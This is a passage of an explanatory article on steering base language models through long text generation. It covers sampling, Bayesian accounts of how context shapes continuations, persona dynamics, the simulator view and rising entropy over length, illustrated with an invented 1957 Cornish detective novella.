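# Controlling Base Language Models in Long Text Generation

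## What a base model does and what it means to control one

A base language model is trained only to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the company trained GPT-2, an early and well-documented example, only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Few people have used a base model. The chat assistants they know began as base models and then went through post-training, which teaches a model to answer questions and carry out requests. Without post-training, a model responds unpredictably to requests, but given the first page of a story, it writes a plausible second page.

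One reason to write long prose with a base model is the suspicion that post-training narrows a model's range. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, write that post-training seems to make a model less able to write as anyone but a helpful assistant. They call this a subjective impression and designed their study to test it. The drawback of a base model is that a user can't simply tell it what to write. Someone who wants forty pages of a particular story has to steer the model with the text already on the page, the settings that control how the software picks each next word, and the choice of which continuations to keep.

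### Tokens and the sampling loop

The pieces a model predicts are called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. At that rate, 20,000 tokens is about 70,000 characters, or roughly 12,000 words.

*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), a paper on a new model design, describes the usual training setup in detail. The researchers turn each document into tokens, add a special end-of-text token after it, and join everything into one long stream, which they cut into stretches of fixed length. At every position in a stretch, the model has to predict the next token. The cuts ignore document boundaries, so one stretch may hold the last lines of a recipe, an end-of-text token and the opening of a court report. A model trained this way learns roughly when a text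 of a given kind tends to finish, and that whatever follows the end-of-text token usually has nothing to do with what came before.

According to Meta's documentation for *Llama 3.1*, which comes in base and instruction-tuned versions, the end-of-text token makes generation stop, and only the base models produce it. A base model therefore stops where the document looks finished, which may be three pages into what the writer intended as a novella.

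Generation is a loop. The software passes the model the context, meaning all the text so far, and the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and passes the whole thing back. (Settings such as temperature, which shifts probability towards or away from the likeliest tokens, and truncation, which removes the unlikely ones, change the draw.) The probability of a whole continuation $y_1,\dots,y_n$ after an opening $x$ is the product of the single steps:

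$$\hat p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \hat p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each sampled token becomes part of the context from which the model predicts the next one. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) stress in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* how much this differs from training, where the model always predicts a single token after real text. During generation, the share of real text shrinks. If a person writes 500 tokens and the model adds 10,000, about 95% of the context is the model's own output, and plain text has no markers showing which part is which.

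The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's current models, so a 20,000-token text would fill 2% of it. Those models are assistants, and an older base model may have a far smaller window. Once the text is longer than the window, the software has to leave some of it out, and the model then predicts without that part.

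### The same request to both kinds of model

In January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3 with post-training added. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, illustrated the difference in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT's answer began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Leike said that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the request appeared on a random web page. On such a page the request could easily be one item in a list of things to explain to children, in which case the most likely continuation is more items.

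Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a fuller example. He prompted two large models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models supplied the fact, but the base model kept going because web pages that contain such a phrase usually continue past the answer. These are single samples, so they illustrate a tendency but don't measure it.

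Milička and colleagues gave a range of models the first 500 words of existing human texts. The base models continued the texts without any instruction. The instruction-tuned models tended to treat the excerpt as a task, answering questions in it, summarizing it or rating it, until the researchers added a request to continue in the same manner and style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which documents the resulting collections of text, reports that in the runs imitating ChatGPT's default set-up, placing this request before the excerpt produced about half the intended amount of text and many refusals, so the team moved it to the end.

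An instruction-tuned model still predicts tokens. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the simplest form of instruction tuning as further training on text in which answers follow questions, with a label before each, until an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question. Meta's prompt formats for Llama 3.1 show the same idea. The base model gets a start marker and then raw text, while the instruction-tuned model gets each message wrapped in markers that identify the speaker as the system, the user or the assistant. Training on human preferences usually follows, and Lambert notes that it works on whole responses, with the model learning which of several responses people prefer.

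A user can push a base model some way towards answering a request by writing the request as the start of a document. The GRAPE paper's example is to replace "Write me a 1000 word essay on..." with "This is a 1000 word essay on...". But in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), paid raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on customers' requests, even when GPT-3 had a prefix meant to put it in an instruction-following mode. The raters were judging how well the models followed requests, so their preference doesn't show which model would write a better late chapter of a long book.

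The distinction between the two kinds has also become less clear, because a current model labeled "base" may well have been trained on a good deal of assistant prose. Milička and colleagues could not rule out that the training text of recent base models such as Llama contained the output of other language models. They valued OpenAI's older davinci-002 for that reason, and compared it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of contamination from fallout.

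### Writing together with a base model

In practice a person rarely lets a base model run for 20,000 tokens unattended. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 63 writers working with GPT-3, without any adaptation to the task, over 1,445 sessions. Each session opened with a short prompt. The writers wrote, asked for suggestions when they liked, accepted or dismissed them, and edited the accepted text and anything before it, in any order. One prompt was about a little pig who had built his house out of depleted uranium and knew not to live in it. GPT-3's suggestions had him living in the basement, building a hut next door, or moving a couple of miles away, and the rest of the story has to be consistent with whichever one the writer accepts.

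In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), another study with GPT-3, participants pressed the Tab key to request suggestions. The software sent the model the prompt and everything the participant had written so far, then returned up to five suggestions. The participant could accept all or part of one, change it, or dismiss them all and ask again. Apart from the sampling settings, the text was the model's only input. So when a person edits a page to improve it, they also change the text the model uses to generate all later pages.

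Suppose a writer wants a detective novella of 20,000 tokens. Detective Sergeant Ruth Pellow is investigating the death of a harbour pilot in a Cornish fishing port in 1957. The narration is in third person and past tense, with short, dry sentences. Pellow is patient and never raises her voice. The pilot drowned at low tide, which matters to the solution, and the killer is the harbourmaster's clerk, whom the reader must not suspect before the last few chapters. The writer writes the opening, and a base model extends it in passages of 100 tokens, about sixty words, which the writer keeps, edits or deletes.

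Such a project can fail suddenly, in a break, or slowly, through drift. An interrogation that stops mid-scene and turns into a reader's review of the book is a break, and so is Pellow screaming at a witness for no reason. Drift happens when her lines get a little chattier with each chapter until she has become a different character, though no single passage causes the change.

### Loss, entropy and control

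Two quantities describe how well a base model predicts and how uncertain it is. Log loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the tokens of real text. Entropy per step is the same average taken over text that the model itself has sampled. In the notation of Cao and colleagues, slightly simplified, with $Y$ for human text and $\hat Y$ for the model's own, the values at position $t$ are

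$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat p(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})\right], \qquad H_t = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat p(\hat Y_t \mid X, \hat Y_{<t})\right]$$

where $X$ is the opening. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and a token at one in a hundred adds 4.61. Ideally the two averages agree, so that the model is about as uncertain in its own text as it is wrong about other people's. When entropy is too high the text tends towards incoherence, and when it is too low, towards repetition.

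Neither number measures control. A model could match human text perfectly on both counts and still turn the Pellow novella into a competent romance.

For control itself, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow definitions from control theory, the part of engineering that deals with steering systems such as robots. They start from a state $x_0$ (here, the text so far), a set $\mathcal{U}$ of inputs that the user can vary, and a measurement $y$ of the output, such as its length or its formality. The reachable set holds every value of $y$ that some sequence of inputs can produce after $t$ steps:

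$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t) = \{\tilde y \mid \exists\, u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ such that } y_t = \tilde y\}$$

A system is controllable on a set of values if the user can reach all of them from every starting state, which is a much stronger requirement than reaching them from one. A user who can get a calm Pellow from a page on which she is already calm may be unable to calm her after the model has made her scream and the scream has stayed in the text. Cheng and colleagues add a condition they call calibration, which means that the output should follow the control setting directly. For example, asking for a slightly drier style should produce a slightly drier style.

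Knowing only that a base model can reach a given text is almost worthless, because under plain sampling nearly every token has some probability, so nearly any text will turn up if someone samples often enough. Cheng and colleagues therefore discard outcomes whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. For a writer, the threshold depends on how many samples they are willing to draw. OpenAI found that GPT-2 needed a few tries to produce a good sample. About half its samples were reasonable on topics common in its training data, and results were poorer on technical or esoteric material.

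For someone writing a novella, controllability therefore has to include how reliably the user's choices give the continuations an intended property, and for how long. Cheng and colleagues tested language and image models and found control "surprisingly fragile" and highly dependent on the model and the task. Because they tested dialogue, however, their results don't show how often control fails in a long document.

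### Why length matters

Suppose each 100-token passage has a 1% chance of containing a break, and the model writes all 200 passages of the novella without intervention. The chance that the novella has no breaks is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. A trial of only 20 passages would probably miss the problem, because it would have no breaks 82% of the time.

| Invented chance of a break per passage | No break in 2,000 tokens | No break in 20,000 tokens |
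|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 90% |

For a 90% chance of a novella with no breaks, the break rate has to fall to about 0.05%, or one passage in 2,000. That rate is hard for a model to reach alone but easier with a writer checking its output. If the model breaks in 1% of passages and the writer catches and replaces 19 of every 20 breaks, about 0.05% of passages in the finished text will contain one.

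All of this assumes that passages are independent, but in real text each passage is part of the context for the next. The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose that half of all attempts get an opening good enough that they never break, while the other half break at 2% per passage. The average rate is still 1%, but about 51% of the novellas now have no breaks, because all the breaks occur in the second half of the attempts. However, Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy per step rises as a sample gets longer. If the chance of a break rises with it, a rate measured on the first twenty passages will be too low for the last twenty.

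## How the text so far shapes what comes next

The usual explanation of how a text shapes its continuation treats prediction as a kind of inference about the text's source. A page of detective prose, for example, might come from a published novel, a story on a writing forum, a parody or a school exercise. The model behaves as if it judged how likely each source is given the text so far, then predicted the next token by averaging the predictions for each source, with more weight on the likelier ones.

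In symbols, with $x$ for the context, $y$ for what follows it and $c$ for a hypothesis about where the text comes from:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c} p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x), \qquad p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

The prior $p(c)$ is the weight of a hypothesis before any context, and it reflects how common such text was in training. The likelihood $p(x\mid c)$ is the probability that a source of that kind would produce exactly this context. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two and rescaling so that all the weights sum to one gives $p(c\mid x)$, the weight after the context.

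The hypothesis can also be about an author or a character. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for conversation, where $c$ is the speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. Training text contains the speakers' words but no labels for their states, so a model can infer the states only from the words.

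### Two hypotheses and 500 tokens

Take the opening of the Pellow novella, and suppose there are only two hypotheses, a published novel and an amateur forum post, at even odds. Suppose also that each token is on average about 1% more probable in a novel. That is 0.01 nats of evidence per token. (A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so evidence in nats adds up where odds would multiply.) After 500 tokens the evidence comes to 5 nats:

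$$\frac{p(\text{novel}\mid x)}{p(\text{forum}\mid x)} = 1 \times e^{500 \times 0.01} = e^{5} \approx 148$$

The odds can reach 148 to 1 without any sentence in those 500 tokens looking especially literary. Suppose the model then produces a passage in which Pellow rolls her eyes at a suspect and says "Um, seriously?", and the writer keeps it. If that passage is about 55 times as likely in a forum post, it shifts the odds by 4 nats the other way, to $e^{1}$, or about 2.7 to 1. The forum post's weight rises from less than 1% to 27%. At the old rate, it takes another 400 tokens of good prose to regain the 4 nats, while deleting the passage restores them immediately.

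The damage depends on how much evidence came before. After 2,000 tokens at the same rate, the evidence would favor the novel by 20 nats, or about 485 million to 1, and the same bad passage would reduce those odds to nearly 9 million to 1. By the strict calculation, then, a single lapse should hardly affect a long, consistent text. There are reasons to doubt this prediction, discussed below.

Nothing in the formula records who wrote the context, so a sentence that the model produced counts as much as one the writer typed. It is tempting to conclude that a model left alone must slide towards its own worst habits. For an exact mixture, that is false on average. The expected weight of a hypothesis after the model has sampled a passage $y$ is

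$$\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)=\sum_{y} p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x)=p(c\mid x)$$

which is the weight it had already. For example, let the forum post stand at 27%, and say that an apology to readers for the late update has a 20% chance of turning up in the next passage of a forum post and a 1% chance in a novel. The apology then appears about 6% of the time and raises the forum's weight to 88%. The other 94% of the time it doesn't appear, and the forum's weight slips to 23%. The two outcomes average out at 27%.

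Any one text still moves toward either the forum or the novel, because each sampled passage stays in the context and makes similar passages more likely. A writer who deletes the apology and samples again does shift the average, because she removes evidence that the text comes from a forum and keeps evidence that it comes from a novel.

### Why training to predict might produce this

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an explanation for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the most probability on "Polish", though nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. In this account, the ability comes from training on real documents, which stay coherent over long stretches.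 To predict the middle of an encyclopedia biography, a model has to infer that the text is a biography and that such texts tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. The same inference then works on a list of examples.

They proved this for an artificial setting where the claim could be made exact. Each training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of $n$ examples from one concept $\theta^*$, with a separator such as a line break between them. The difficulty is that such a prompt resembles no training document. After "German", a biography continues with "physicist" and hardly ever with "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is improbable even under the right concept.

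The proof compares each rival concept with the right one. The rival's share of the prediction carries a factor $e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If that average is negative, the factor shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, just as the forum post's odds did above. This happens whenever

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

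The left side is the total evidence, in nats, that the $k$ tokens of one example give on average for the right concept over a rival concept. The right side is the penalty for the artificial beginnings and joins. If the inequality holds for every rival, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. If some rivals are too similar to the right concept to rule out, the error still falls as each example gets longer.

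Longer examples help because they give the model more evidence between one awkward join and the next. Xie and colleagues didn't test prose, but if the result carries over, 500 tokens of continuous narrative should establish a style better than ten 50-token snippets.

Xie and colleagues ran their experiments with small models on small synthetic data, with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with their length, up to 10 tokens. Examples didn't help when the researchers trained a model on a single concept or on data with random transitions, which suggests that the mixture of coherent sources matters and that variety alone isn't enough. Learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. In some settings a few examples were worse than none, and accuracy recovered only as more were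 added. The researchers suspect that the prompt's unnatural format interfered at first.

All of this assumes a model that has fitted its training distribution exactly. Kang and colleagues tested how closely real base models do this. They had seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each, write the next human turn in conversations from five collections. The base models gave real human replies about as much probability as their own samples, while the instruction-tuned models gave their own replies far more probability than the human ones. On MAUVE, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the distributions of two sets of texts match, the base models reached 0.95 to 0.97 on three of the collections. These results are for single turns, but the match gets worse over longer samples, as shown by the rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues measured.

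### How quickly behaviour changes

Researchers have now directly measured how the behaviour of ordinary-sized models changes with the amount of evidence, but only for instruction-tuned models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

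Their main test was a series of yes-or-no questions about personality. Each asked whether a statement, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", was something the model would say. Before each question, the researchers placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant always answered as one persona would. The five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The right answer for the persona was yes half the time, so a model couldn't succeed just by always answering yes. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model and averaged it over 100 random sets of exchanges at each of 25 context lengths. They also varied activation steering, a method that adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a trait.

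Their formula for the log odds of the persona, with $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, is

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the starting position, strongly negative for a persona that post-training has suppressed. The constant $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ is a discount that makes later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues call the resulting probability a belief, but all they measure is how often the answers match the persona. With invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and no steering, the formula gives:

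| Examples in context | Log odds | Probability of an answer in persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The first four examples raise the log odds by 2 nats, and examples 26 through 49 together do the same. But the first four raise the probability by less than two points, while the later 24 raise it by 46. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, steep around the crossover at 50%, and then flat again. Steering shifts this curve sideways, so if $a\,m$ were 2 in this example, the crossover would come at 16 examples instead of 36.

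The real models followed curves of this shape. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data, and its predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. The other two small models did about as well on the probabilities, but Qwen's crossover correlation was lower, at 0.91. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needed only a few examples to take on a persona, far fewer than the small models often needed. In a different task, with shuffled labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, the correlation was 0.96. The correlation was lowest, at 0.87, for traits that the models already tended to show.

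These correlations are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. The researchers fitted four numbers to each combination of model and persona and held out data by steering strength, so every fit included curves for neighbouring strengths over the full range of examples. Nobody has shown that the formula, fitted only to a model's behaviour over the first 20 examples, can predict when that behaviour will change. Many other S-shaped formulas would also fit curves like these. The formula was fitted to averages, so we can infer little from the fits about any single context. The better evidence for the theory is that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log scale, as the theory predicts.

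If prose works the same way, each chatty line a writer accepts from Pellow shifts the log odds, even if the first several have no visible effect. The writer may conclude that such lines are harmless, when a few more might visibly change Pellow.

Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality in an instruction-tuned model's answers largely independent of the context. That is too strong for Bigelow's models, since a few dozen consistent examples were enough to replace the default personality with a psychopath's, at least in one-word answers. It seems more accurate to say that post-training gives the assistant a much larger initial weight in the mixture than any other persona. A base model has no such dominant persona, so it should take less text to establish a narrator or to lose one. That follows from the formula, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't test it on base models.

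### Authors, characters and simulators

*All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts by a pseudonymous writer who has worked closely with base models, gives evidence that a base model can narrow down who wrote a text. janus gave GPT-4's base model the text of comments from an online discussion and looked at the probability it assigned to each author's name. The model assigned about 92% to gwern, a prolific essayist, for gwern's text, and about 6% to Beth Barnes for hers. Another user replied that gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site. That is a fair reason not to treat 92% as typical, but gwern being an easy case fits the formula, because a frequent author has both a high prior and a well-known style. Even 6% is high when so many people might have written the comment.

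A writer using a base model therefore gives the model evidence about the text's author, even without meaning to. Short, dry sentences about a Cornish harbour in 1957 are more likely to come from some writers than others, and the model's continuations will have those writers' habits of plot as well as style.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a model's characters in two ways. The simpler description is that the model plays a role, continuing the text as such a person would talk. But the model has only the text so far, whereas an actor knows the part in advance. For closer work, they therefore prefer a description from an essay janus published in 2022, in which the model with its sampling loop is a simulator and the characters it produces are simulacra. At any point, many possible characters fit the text so far, each with some probability,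 and every new token rules some of them out. They compare this process to improvised theatre.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as their test case. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something consistent with all its replies. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent, because it had not chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but anyone who can regenerate a chatbot's replies can try it.

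A whodunit works much like twenty questions. The human author of a detective story usually knows the killer before writing the clues. A base model given the first eight chapters of the Pellow novella has only a probability for each suspect, so if the writer samples the last chapter five times, there may be three different murderers. The model will reliably make the harbourmaster's clerk the murderer only if the text makes him the likeliest candidate, which the writer has carefully avoided. For twenty questions, Shanahan and colleagues mention having the chatbot record its object in notes that the player can't see. The equivalent here would be a note naming the killer that is in the model's context but not in the finished book.

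The same reasoning applies to character sketches. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits describes a very large group of people, so two runs from one list will produce two people who contradict each other, which they don't regard as a model error. They advise adding each new trait to the context once it has appeared, because later text may otherwise contradict it, and using a long life story instead of a list to specify one particular person. The model fills in whatever the text leaves out with patterns from its training data. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that slides into playing a rejected lover because the love triangle is such a familiar plot. If the opening says only that Pellow is patient and quiet, the model could easily give her a drinking problem and a dead husband, since so many fictional detectives have them.

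Instruction-tuned models tend to put more of a description into each turn than base models do. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, the model played a traveller with a private list of about ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened by asking how the traveller was, the real person said "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." and the base model replied almost identically. The instruction-tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Instruction-tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Part of the gap arises because the instruction-tuned models repeated the list's wording, which made their preferences easier for the model doing the counting to spot. Still, a writer who tells an instruction-tuned model in advance that the clerk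 is guilty should probably check that the story doesn't reveal it too early.

The simulator description is mainly useful for distinguishing the model from the character. On this view, a base model has no voice of its own, so if Pellow suddenly screams at a witness, the scream is one thing that a character consistent with the text might do, not a sign of the model's true nature. The useful question is what in the text made the scream probable. Shanahan and colleagues are careful not to claim that the characters exist as separate objects inside the network. The description also adds no mathematics to the mixture formula, so working out how likely the scream was still requires the probabilities.

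### Is it really Bayesian?

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) challenge the inference account and conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their argument uses a property related to the averaging result above. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a possibly unfair coin. Its forecast for flip 51 should equal its forecast for flip 60, averaged over the results it might generate for flips 51 to 59, because flips the model makes up contain no information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property, and it holds for any Bayesian learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. They call a violation an "introspective hallucination" because the model has changed its forecast based on data it invented.

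In their example, a drug trial stops halfway and a company has a model fill in the data for the missing 50 patients. If the property fails, the conclusion about the drug may depend on which patient the model fills in first.

The test covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range of a proper Bayesian calculation for the next 25, but GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures were more frequent over the next 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even over a short stretch, and GPT-3.5 failed under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

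The larger GPT-3 did better on coin flips than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. The bell-curve results don't follow that order, so the coin-flip results are weak evidence that base models are closer to Bayesian inference than instruction-tuned models.

The failures that Falck and colleagues found rule out a particular kind of Bayesian learner, one that assumes order doesn't matter, but they don't refute the mixture account. A statistician would want such a learner for a drug trial, but order matters in a novel. It can also matter in a string of zeros and ones on a web page, which might be a student's attempt to look random or part of a structured file. A model that gave weight to such hypotheses could change its forecast along the way and still obey Bayes' rule.

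But this defence can make the account untestable, because any model's output can count as a mixture if one chooses the hypotheses afterwards. In the extreme case, the only hypothesis is that the text came from this model, and no result could contradict it. The account yields predictions only once someone has specified the hypotheses and how strongly the text favours each.

By that standard, the prediction about direction does best. More text of one kind makes that kind more probable, as happened in Xie and colleagues' small models and in all four models that Bigelow and colleagues tested. There are exceptions, such as the settings where a few examples were worse than none. The prediction that a model playing twenty questions doesn't commit to an object in advance also holds, but it would hold for any system that samples from probabilities and keeps no hidden record, Bayesian or not.

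The predictions about amounts are less accurate. Bigelow and colleagues started from a simple likelihood under which evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, but they had to add the discount $\alpha$ to fit real models. Suppose a similar discount applies to tokens of prose, with an invented $\alpha$ of 0.5, and that the first 500 tokens of the novella still provide 5 nats of evidence. Then 2,000 tokens provide 10 nats instead of 20, and a lapse of 4 nats leaves the novel ahead by about 400 to 1 instead of 9 million to 1. The long text is still safer than the short one, but by much less than the simple likelihood predicts.

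The order of examples also affects a model's output. Xie and colleagues tested sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set, although the order of independent examples should make little difference. A writer who places three sample paragraphs before a story can't assume that each will have about the same influence wherever it appears.

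Under the strict formula, a fact on page one also influences page forty at full strength, as long as it is still in the context window. Kang and colleagues say that base models "may lose some of the human's internal state over long contexts", so the text may gradually stop reflecting a speaker's intentions. Their experiments were on conversations, so they don't show how fast this happens in a story. If it happens at all, though, a description of Pellow in the first chapter will not be enough to keep her consistent for the whole book.

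The averaging result matters most for a model writing by itself, and Falck and colleagues saw it fail more often over longer stretches of generated data. They had expected this, because a small chance of going off course at each step adds up with length, just as the chance of a break does. They kept most of their tests short to be fair to the models. A 20,000-token novella can't be kept that short, and its errors are not guaranteed to cancel out.

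## How generation changes with length

When a base model writes a slightly odd sentence, that sentence becomes part of the text it must continue. In training, the model always continued real text, which contains fewer such sentences, so its next sentence will probably be a little worse. Researchers call this error accumulation, and it can make a model write badly at length even if it predicts real text very well.

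As an extreme example, suppose a model predicts perfectly except that at every token it has a 1% chance of switching permanently to random tokens. On real text, this flaw adds only about 0.01 nats per token to the log loss, because the model still gives each real token at least 99% of the probability it should have. But when the model generates text by itself, 63% of its texts turn to noise within 100 tokens, and more than 99% within 500.

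### How large the error can get

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, worked out a limit on the damage. They start from $\varepsilon$, the amount per token by which a model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the excess adds up to $T\varepsilon$. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can differ between two distributions, and the limit grows with the square root of this total. Taking the model's own negative log probability as the quantity, and writing $M$ for the size of the vocabulary, they get

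$$\left|\,\text{log loss} - \text{average entropy per step}\,\right| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The bound applies to a model with a very small share of uniformly random text mixed in, which keeps any probability from being almost zero. Cao and colleagues restate the result more simply: at step $t$, entropy can differ from log loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 nats, that is 1 nat after 100 tokens, 3.2 nats after 1,000 and 14 nats after 20,000. A token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy of only 10.8 nats, so the bound places no limit on entropy for a text as long as the Pellow novella.

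Braverman and colleagues also show that no tighter worst-case bound is possible, so low log loss can't guarantee good long texts. Real models may not come near this worst case, but all four language models they tested were more uncertain in their own text than on human text. GPT-2 had the largest gap. Its log loss on real text was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely next words, while in its own text the number was 61.2, a difference of about 0.95 nats. The smallest rise was from 28.1 to 34.7.

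### Rising entropy in base models

In November 2025, Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 much newer base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to continue three kinds of human text: Wikipedia articles, stories written in response to prompts on a Reddit forum, and solutions to programming problems. The model was given 128 tokens of each text, along with the writing prompt for stories and the problem for programming solutions. The researchers used 5,000 examples in each setting and limited samples to 1,024 tokens.

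On the human texts, log loss stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, so length alone did not make the models' predictions worse. In the texts the models generated, entropy per step kept rising, and the gap between entropy and log loss widened with every few hundred tokens.

Excerpts from one of the Qwen models show how its text varied with entropy. Below 1 nat per token, the model produced a numbered list of tropical storms and what reads like a memorized encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office*. Around 2.5 nats, it wrote fluent, plausible encyclopedia prose. Near 5 nats, a passage about drinks included the phrase "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups", and at 7.6 nats the text was scraps of web code. Similarity to human text, on the same MAUVE measure that Kang and colleagues used, dropped when entropy was too high or too low.

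The entropy curves are averages over thousands of samples, so the curves alone don't show whether a rise comes from drift, where every sample becomes slightly looser, or from breaks, where some samples collapse into nonsense and the rest stay as good as ever. For example, the average at token 1,000 would be up by 0.3 nats if every sample had risen by that much, or if one sample in ten had risen by 3 nats and the others hadn't changed. A writer would want to handle these two problems differently.

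### Derailing on a rare token

Cao and colleagues offer a simplified model of how breaks in generation might cause the rise. They treat the language model as a word counter trained on $m$ tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary in which the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. It generates text by drawing from the tokens in its training data. It behaves normally as long as every token in the context appeared at least twice in training. Once it generates a token that appeared only once, it draws all later tokens from a "derailed" distribution whose entropy is higher by $C_H$.

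If $q$ is the chance of producing such a token at any step and $H_0$ is the normal entropy, the expected entropy at step $t$ is

$$H_t = H_0 + \left(1-(1-q)^t\right)C_H \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C_H$$

The straight-line approximation holds while $qt$ is small. If $q$ is one in ten thousand, about 10% of texts have derailed by token 1,000, and the average has risen in a nearly straight line. By token 20,000, 86% have derailed, and the curve is flattening because few texts are left to derail. In the Pellow novella, the rare token might be an obscure word for a harbour tax, after which the model has almost no basis for predicting the next token.

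The counter never recovers once it derails, but real models probably do, at least sometimes. The counter also doesn't represent meaning. Cao and colleagues suggest that for a real model the rare items are ideas or situations that appeared only once in its training data, and that these have the same lopsided distribution as words.

The simplified model does make a prediction about size. For large $m$, the chance of derailing shrinks as

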